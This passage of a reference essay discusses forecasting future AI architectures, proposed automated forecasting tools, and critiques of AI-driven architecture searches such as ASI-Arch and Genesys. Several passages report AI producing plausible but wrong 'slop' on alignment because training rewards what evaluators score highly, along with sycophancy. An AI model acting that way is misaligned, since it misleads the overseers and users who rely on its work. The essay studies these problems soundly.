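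However, the fast trend measures how well a model chooses experiments when it sees each result before choosing the next, whereas someone forecasting an architecture may wait years for a result. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scores and the scoring method on four tasks, Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, though with so few tasks the drop could be due to chance. Models also improved much more slowly on their test of predicting results without running the experiments. If that trend continues, models will close 90 per cent of the gap by October 2030, with an interval from October 2029 to December 2031. The quality of the models' final solutions, regardless of computing time, has doubled only every 14.6 months, without accelerating.

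Large changes are also rare, so there are few examples to learn from. Wen and colleagues had 6,000 pairs for training, and Ko and colleagues had nearly half a million programs. A list of the changes since 2017 that altered how leading models work could fit on one page, and companies keep many of the details secret. The agents' own experiments won't supply many more examples soon. Jaffe and Sherburn classified 540 of the models' final solutions by originality and found none with a newly invented component. The human experts' solutions contained none either, so this probably reflects the tasks and the 40-hour limit as much as any weakness of the models.

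The models also have habits that would make them worse at interpreting scaling experiments. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment, while the best human experts in the benchmark first measured how much a score varied between identical runs and later ignored any improvement smaller than that. Measuring this variation would help a forecaster decide whether the Mamba-2 hybrid really fell behind the transformer at a billion parameters or the transformer had a lucky run.

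Language models will therefore probably predict small experiments reliably long before they can do the same for large architectural changes. A direct test would give a model the results of several designs at small sizes and ask it to rank the designs at a size it hasn't seen. Public records contain only a few such comparisons, but the largest AI companies have probably run many more. If the companies' records are enough to train a good forecaster, they could have one years before outside safety researchers do.

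## Proposals to automate the forecast

A language model that can predict the results of small experiments could become part of a tool that does much of a forecaster's work. Forethought, a research organisation that studies how society can prepare for advanced AI, has proposed several forecasting tools, though none specifically for architectures. Its *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) argues that people who want to prevent existential catastrophes, such as human extinction, should speed up protective applications of AI instead of waiting for the market to supply them. These applications include forecasting, negotiation and automated safety research.

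Speeding up a protective tool by a few months may be enough if it then arrives before the danger it protects against. Forethought thinks longer speed-ups are possible for tools that companies have little commercial reason to build. It recommends collecting examples of good work for training, devising tests, building scaffolds and persuading AI companies to devote computing power to these tools. It suggests that perhaps 30 per cent of people working on existential risk should already be focusing on this.

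### Forecasts and scenarios on request

Forethought's *Design sketches* (2026) explains how two such tools could work. In one, "ambient superforecasting", a person types a question in ordinary words and gets a probability as good as one from a superforecaster, someone with an unusually accurate forecasting record. The system first turns the question into several precise ones, perhaps with the user's help. A model fine-tuned for forecasting then looks up how often similar things have happened, searches for other evidence and gives each question a probability. The system explains the results and how they might differ from what the user wanted to know. For example, someone who asked whether agents will have memory in 2028 might get one probability for stored notes and another for weight updates.

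Automated forecasting systems are fairly easy to evaluate because anyone can score their answers once the questions resolve. Forethought suggests a platform that generates large numbers of questions and continually compares forecasting systems on them. Developers could also run backtests.

Open tournaments are a cleaner test than backtests, because people and AI systems answer the same questions before anyone knows the results. Forethought wrote in February 2026 that current AI systems were comparable to strong human performers, but that their calibration was inconsistent and they often failed to recognise when a question was unlike anything they had trained on. Such questions, including those about new architectures, are often the most important, and past frequencies help least with them. On the yes-or-no questions about scientific advances described earlier, GPT-5.4 did worse than someone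 who always answered no. A system could therefore do well in a tournament about elections and prices but still forecast architectures poorly. A tournament with 50 questions about components would be more relevant.

With Forethought's other tool, "scenario planning on tap", the user describes a situation and a possible action. The system identifies the main actors, has language models play them, and uses another model as a "game master" to decide what follows from their choices. It repeats this hundreds of times, then reports how often each outcome occurred and which decisions changed the outcome. The *AI 2027* team did something similar by hand in its tabletop exercises.

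Such scenarios are harder to evaluate because a scenario set in 2030 can't be checked until then. Forethought proposes running the system on historical situations, comparing its near-term results with prediction markets, and keeping a record of the parts that resolve. It warns that a biased game master would distort everything that follows. Suppose 270 of 300 simulated companies keep their models' reasoning in text. If the game master assumes that readable reasoning has almost no drawbacks, the 90 per cent figure reflects that assumption, and another 300 runs with the same game master would add no evidence.

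### Research that people can't check

Herd thinks mechanistic forecasting may be hard to automate, so developers in a hurry may neglect it. Wentworth's worry about AI-written research suggests one reason it may be hard. He expects a company to ask an AI of roughly human ability how to align a much more powerful one. He thinks the AI will produce "slop", work that looks right at first glance but isn't, and the company's staff won't be able to tell. This could end in catastrophe even if the AI never tried to deceive anyone.

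In the discussion of *The Case Against AI Control Research*, Wentworth traces the problem to reinforcement learning, which rewards whatever evaluators score highly. When evaluators can't verify the work, an answer that appeals to their biases can score higher than a correct one. He notes that AI already does its most impressive work in areas like mathematics and programming competitions, where answers are easiest to check. He therefore expects AI to make breakthroughs in some fields while still producing slop about alignment.

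A model can easily write a coherent five-page forecast of how stored memories will change an agent's goals, and a reader may have no quick way to tell whether the mechanism is real. But unlike theories of how to align a superintelligence, architecture forecasts eventually turn out right or wrong without anyone having to build something dangerous to test them. People can also check some intermediate claims immediately, such as how much memory a design needs.

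In *Human-like metacognitive skills will reduce LLM slop*, Herd proposes better metacognition as a possible remedy. He argues that people catch many errors through habits they hardly notice, such as pausing to ask what to think about next or making the best case against a conclusion they like. His main evidence is a 2025 study in which Kargupta and colleagues compared people thinking aloud with the written reasoning of 18 models on the same problems. The people spent much more time thinking about their strategy. The models often rechecked claims they had already verified. They also used fewer strategies on loosely structured problems, a category that includes forecasting an architecture, even though they needed more for these problems.

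Some of the gap may be easy to close. Herd cites research in which probes could partly predict whether a model's answer was correct, so the model has information about its errors that it doesn't fully use. Other researchers improved results on difficult mathematics by training models to criticise their own work. But when Kargupta and colleagues prompted models to use better strategies, performance fell almost as often as it improved. Herd also agreed with a reader that better metacognition might do little about sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, because training rewards it. Forecasters can reduce sycophancy by not telling the model which answer they favour.

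For a safety team choosing a project, trusting a bad forecast can be worse than having none, so it matters whether AI assistants fail by writing convincing slop or by admitting that they don't know. One participant in a discussion of *Anti-Slop Interventions* disagrees, arguing that people will build superintelligence either way.

### Running the architecture search now

If AI systems will design future architectures, an automated search run today provides a sample of what they may find. In such a search, a language model proposes a change to a network, writes the code, trains a small version, and uses the results to propose another change.

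*Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes ASI-Arch, a system that searched for better linear attention layers. It started from DeltaNet, the predecessor of Gated DeltaNet, and ran 1,773 experiments on networks with 20 million parameters. About 150 designs were then tested at 340 million parameters, and five at 1.3 billion. The whole search took about 20,000 GPU hours. Xu and colleagues count 105 designs as state of the art. The paper's original title described the result as an "AlphaGo moment", after the program that beat the best human Go players. *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (2026) cites it under that title.

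| Design at 1.3 billion parameters | Average accuracy | Training speed (tokens per second) | Peak memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeltaNet | 51.04 | 5,063 | 11.4 GB |
| Gated DeltaNet | 50.46 | 4,959 | 11.5 GB |
| Mamba-2 | 51.38 | 4,476 | 11.3 GB |
| ASI-Arch's five finalists | 51.11–52.01 | 3,426–4,168 | 16.3–22.8 GB |

The results are more modest than that title implies. The best finalist scored 0.97 points higher than DeltaNet, but the finalists train 18 to 32 per cent more slowly and need 42 to 99 per cent more memory, so a developer might do better by training DeltaNet for longer. The finalists' average gain was 0.77 points on the benchmarks used in the search and 0.29 on new ones. Xu and colleagues take the gain on new benchmarks as evidence against overfitting, but its smaller size suggests that the search partly overfitted to the benchmarks it used.

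The most worrying result for a forecaster is that Gated DeltaNet scores below DeltaNet on this accuracy measure, mainly because of a single benchmark. Gated DeltaNet predicts text slightly better, and Alibaba and others went on to use it, so a forecaster who relied on the accuracy score would have picked the wrong layer.

The search also stayed close to known ideas. Xu and colleagues had a language model classify where the ideas in the 105 designs came from. It attributed 48.6 per cent to published papers, 44.8 per cent to the search's own earlier results and 6.6 per cent to original thinking. The best designs relied heavily on gates, which control how much of each signal passes through. The scoring may partly explain this preference, because a third of each design's score came from a language model judge, whose scale gave DeltaNet 5 points and Gated DeltaNet the maximum of 10.

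Genesys, the system described in *Language Modeling by Language Models* (Cheng, Clark and Richardson, 2025), searched more widely. It started from five human designs, including a transformer and Mamba-2. Some agents proposed new designs by altering one part of a design or combining parts of two, and other agents reviewed the proposals. The system trained 1,062 new designs, about 1,000 of them at 14 million parameters and progressively fewer at larger sizes, up to 350 million.

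Cheng and colleagues report that the new designs beat the human ones on six of nine benchmarks. They compared the best of five new designs with the best of five human ones on each benchmark, and no single new design won more than two. If the two groups were equally good and the benchmarks independent, the new designs would still win at least six about a quarter of the time. On average accuracy, the best new design scored 61.81 and the transformer 61.78. The other four new designs scored below both the transformer and Mamba-2. Genesys therefore shows that agents can produce many working designs, but not that they can find designs better than the human ones.

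In *Agentic Neural Architecture Search* (2026), a language model's proposals improved a network quickly and then stopped helping. A conventional search program then found further gains by trying different combinations of the design's parts. The paper attributes this difference to the language model's proposals being close to independent guesses, which don't systematically test how several choices interact.

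*Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (Safdar and Saadeldin, 2026) describes an agent that ran about 100 experiments on an image network over ten weeks. One early change produced about 80 per cent of the gain on a small image test. The agent then made little progress for dozens of experiments, until the researchers gave it access to the literature and changed several other things. It kept a change only if the change immediately beat the best design so far, so it would have discarded a component that improved the results only after a second change. The researchers later gave it five examples of directions to explore, and it tried versions of all five, so a forecaster who gives an agent such a list may mostly get their own expectations back.

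*Auto-Research Arena* (2026) reports the most encouraging result for forecasters. Its agents searched with several goals and made 32 findings. Those that tried to get more out of fewer parameters arrived at a looped transformer, the kind of design that GPT-6 Astra reportedly uses. But researchers had already published looped designs, so the agents may have remembered the idea instead of working it out. A fairer test would use a language model whose training data ends before a design was published, and check whether the search still finds that design.

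Some newer work corrects weaknesses of the older searches. *Building AI Research Teams for Autonomous Discovery of Linear Attention Architectures* (2026) gives every design the same total computation, so a slower design trains on fewer tokens. Its 16 AI researchers worked through 80 rounds at 150 million parameters, and the best design was then scaled up to 1.3 billion. *What an Autonomous Agent Discovers About Molecular Transformer Design* (2026) uses 3,106 experiments to distinguish gains due to the architecture from those due to better training settings.

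Even a good search doesn't directly give the probability that companies will adopt a component. Suppose 12 of 20 runs find a certain layer. Laplace's rule then gives a chance of 13/22, or 59 per cent, that another such run would find it. If there is a 50 per cent chance that its advantage lasts in large models and a 40 per cent chance that a leading developer then adopts it, the forecast is 0.59 × 0.5 × 0.4, or about 12 per cent. The 59 per cent is itself doubtful, because all the runs may use language models trained on the same papers.

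ASI-Arch and Genesys also search only for new network layers or blocks, so they can't find a scaffold that stores lessons, a training method that makes reasoning less readable, or an agent that updates its own weights after release. They cover little more than one of the features that safety methods rely on, the type of network that interpretability tools must analyze.

### A pipeline for architecture forecasts

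The pipeline below is this reference's own synthesis. Its parts exist in some form, but the whole is untested.

1. **Gather papers and released models.** Genesys has a library of 297 papers with code. When Xu and colleagues replaced their own summaries of the literature with ones from an AI research tool, a short run scored about as well (2.55, compared with 2.52). A person still has to add what papers leave out, such as credible reports about secret designs. To find gaps, a specialist can write down 20 components from memory and count how many the collection missed.

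2. **List the components.** Each entry should record a component's function, when researchers proposed it and which released models use it. Language models can fill in the entries, but a person should compare a random sample with the original papers and merge components that have several names. If two separate extractions disagree often, the list isn't reliable enough to use.

3. **Generate combinations.** A program can carry out the morphological analysis described earlier, and a language model can suggest options that the list lacks. Scaffolds deserve particular attention. According to *Cognitive Models and AI Algorithms Provide Templates for Designing Language Agents* (2026), developers rarely search the full range of agent designs and rely on intuition, manual design or even chance, so they may overlook a good design. A person has to check which combinations the program strikes out. Proposals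 that are nearly copies of one another are a sign of failure.

4. **Criticise them.** In Genesys, a reviewer agent scores each proposal before another agent writes code. A reviewer of forecasts should also say which claim would have to be false for developers to reject the design. People can test it with planted errors, such as a layer that lets the network see the tokens it is supposed to predict. If the reviewer accepts four of ten flawed designs, its approval of the others means little. People still have to judge the arguments about what companies want, which are much harder to test this way.

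5. **Estimate probabilities.** A forecasting model can estimate the probability of each component, including how it depends on the others. Software can check that the probabilities are consistent with one another. A person has to write the resolution criteria. Warning signs are poor Brier scores on questions that resolve within months, and answers that change when someone only rewords the question.

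6. **Run small experiments.** The most useful experiments could change a probability that a safety team relies on. Agents can write the code if software checks it. Genesys turned 92 per cent of test proposals into valid code, but only 30 per cent without its automatic checker. A person should confirm that rival designs had equal computation and equally careful tuning. If an advantage disappears in a repeat run or shrinks at each larger size, it probably won't matter in a leading model.

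7. **Update the forecast.** Forethought imagines software that passes each new piece of information through a database and flags conclusions that may need rethinking. A person must decide whether the information really is new. *ASI-Evolve* (2026), for example, reports the same 1,773 rounds, 105 designs and 0.97-point gain as ASI-Arch, alongside other results about training data. A pipeline that treated them as two searches would count the same evidence twice. Probabilities that rise with the number of articles, even without new experiments, would reveal this mistake.

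If each step gives a correct result 90 per cent of the time and the errors are independent, all seven steps will be correct only 48 per cent of the time. People need to check each step individually, because an early mistake may be hard to see in a polished final forecast. Gathering papers and listing components are the best steps to automate now, since a person can quickly compare the output with its sources. Wentworth's problem is more likely to affect the criticism and probabilities.

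### Whether automation would speed up dangerous AI

Tools that help safety researchers predict AI designs might also help companies build them. Forethought's *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) discusses this objection for protective applications in general. A negotiation tool has little to do with core AI research, so it would affect the pace of AI mainly by attracting investment or drawing talented people away from other projects. A tool that automates research could have a larger effect. For such a tool, Forethought would weigh the benefit of having it earlier against how much better prepared the world would be if advanced AI arrived later.

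Suppose safety researchers have 36 months before dangerous AI arrives, and a forecasting tool shortens this by one month. The tool must make the remaining 35 months of safety work at least 2.9 per cent more productive (1/35) to make up for the lost month. If it shortens the time by three months, the figure rises to 9.1 per cent (3/33). The true threshold is higher, because this calculation leaves out everyone else who would have used the extra time, such as governments.

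Collecting papers and scoring forecasts probably help outsiders more than companies, since a company already knows its own plans. Searching for better architectures is capabilities research. Xu and colleagues published their software and all 105 designs, so anyone can continue the work. But a large AI company could easily afford such a search itself, since theirs cost about $40,000 at an assumed price of $2 per GPU hour. Forethought points out that market forces can outweigh an effort to speed up an application that companies already want. This makes funding another architecture search less useful, but it also limits the harm. The harm would be greater if the search found a much better design or explored a direction that companies had neglected.

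A similar dispute appears in the discussion of Wentworth's essay. A commenter argued that methods for getting useful research out of AI would speed up work on superintelligence at least as much as work on alignment. Alignment would stay as far behind, or fall further, unless governments or companies also agreed on some kind of pause. Buck Shlegeris, a leading advocate of the control research that Wentworth was criticising, replied that the same objection applies to anything that gives AI developers more options. He acknowledged that this doesn't make the objection wrong, but he still considers methods that improve the trade-off between safety and usefulness a good bet.

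The commenter's objection applies more strongly to better metacognition than to a database of components, because metacognition would make a model better at almost everything. Herd concedes that better metacognition would speed progress towards self-improving AI. He says he isn't advocating the work, but others are already doing it and he wants alignment plans to take it into account.

Forecasts could also help people influence which design wins. Forethought suggests helping safer approaches to AI succeed, for instance by favouring agents built from language models and scaffolds over agents trained as a single system, because scaffolded agents are more transparent. A forecast could identify a promising safe design while it is still short of money, when outside support is most likely to matter. Forethought also has doubts about this strategy, because rich companies often develop the dominant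 approach, which approach wins may be partly inevitable, and supporting a whole approach could speed up AI more than supporting a single application would.

A safety group that uses automated search can limit the risk by running only experiments that might change which project a safety team chooses. It can then publish how often each component appeared and keep the code for the best designs private.
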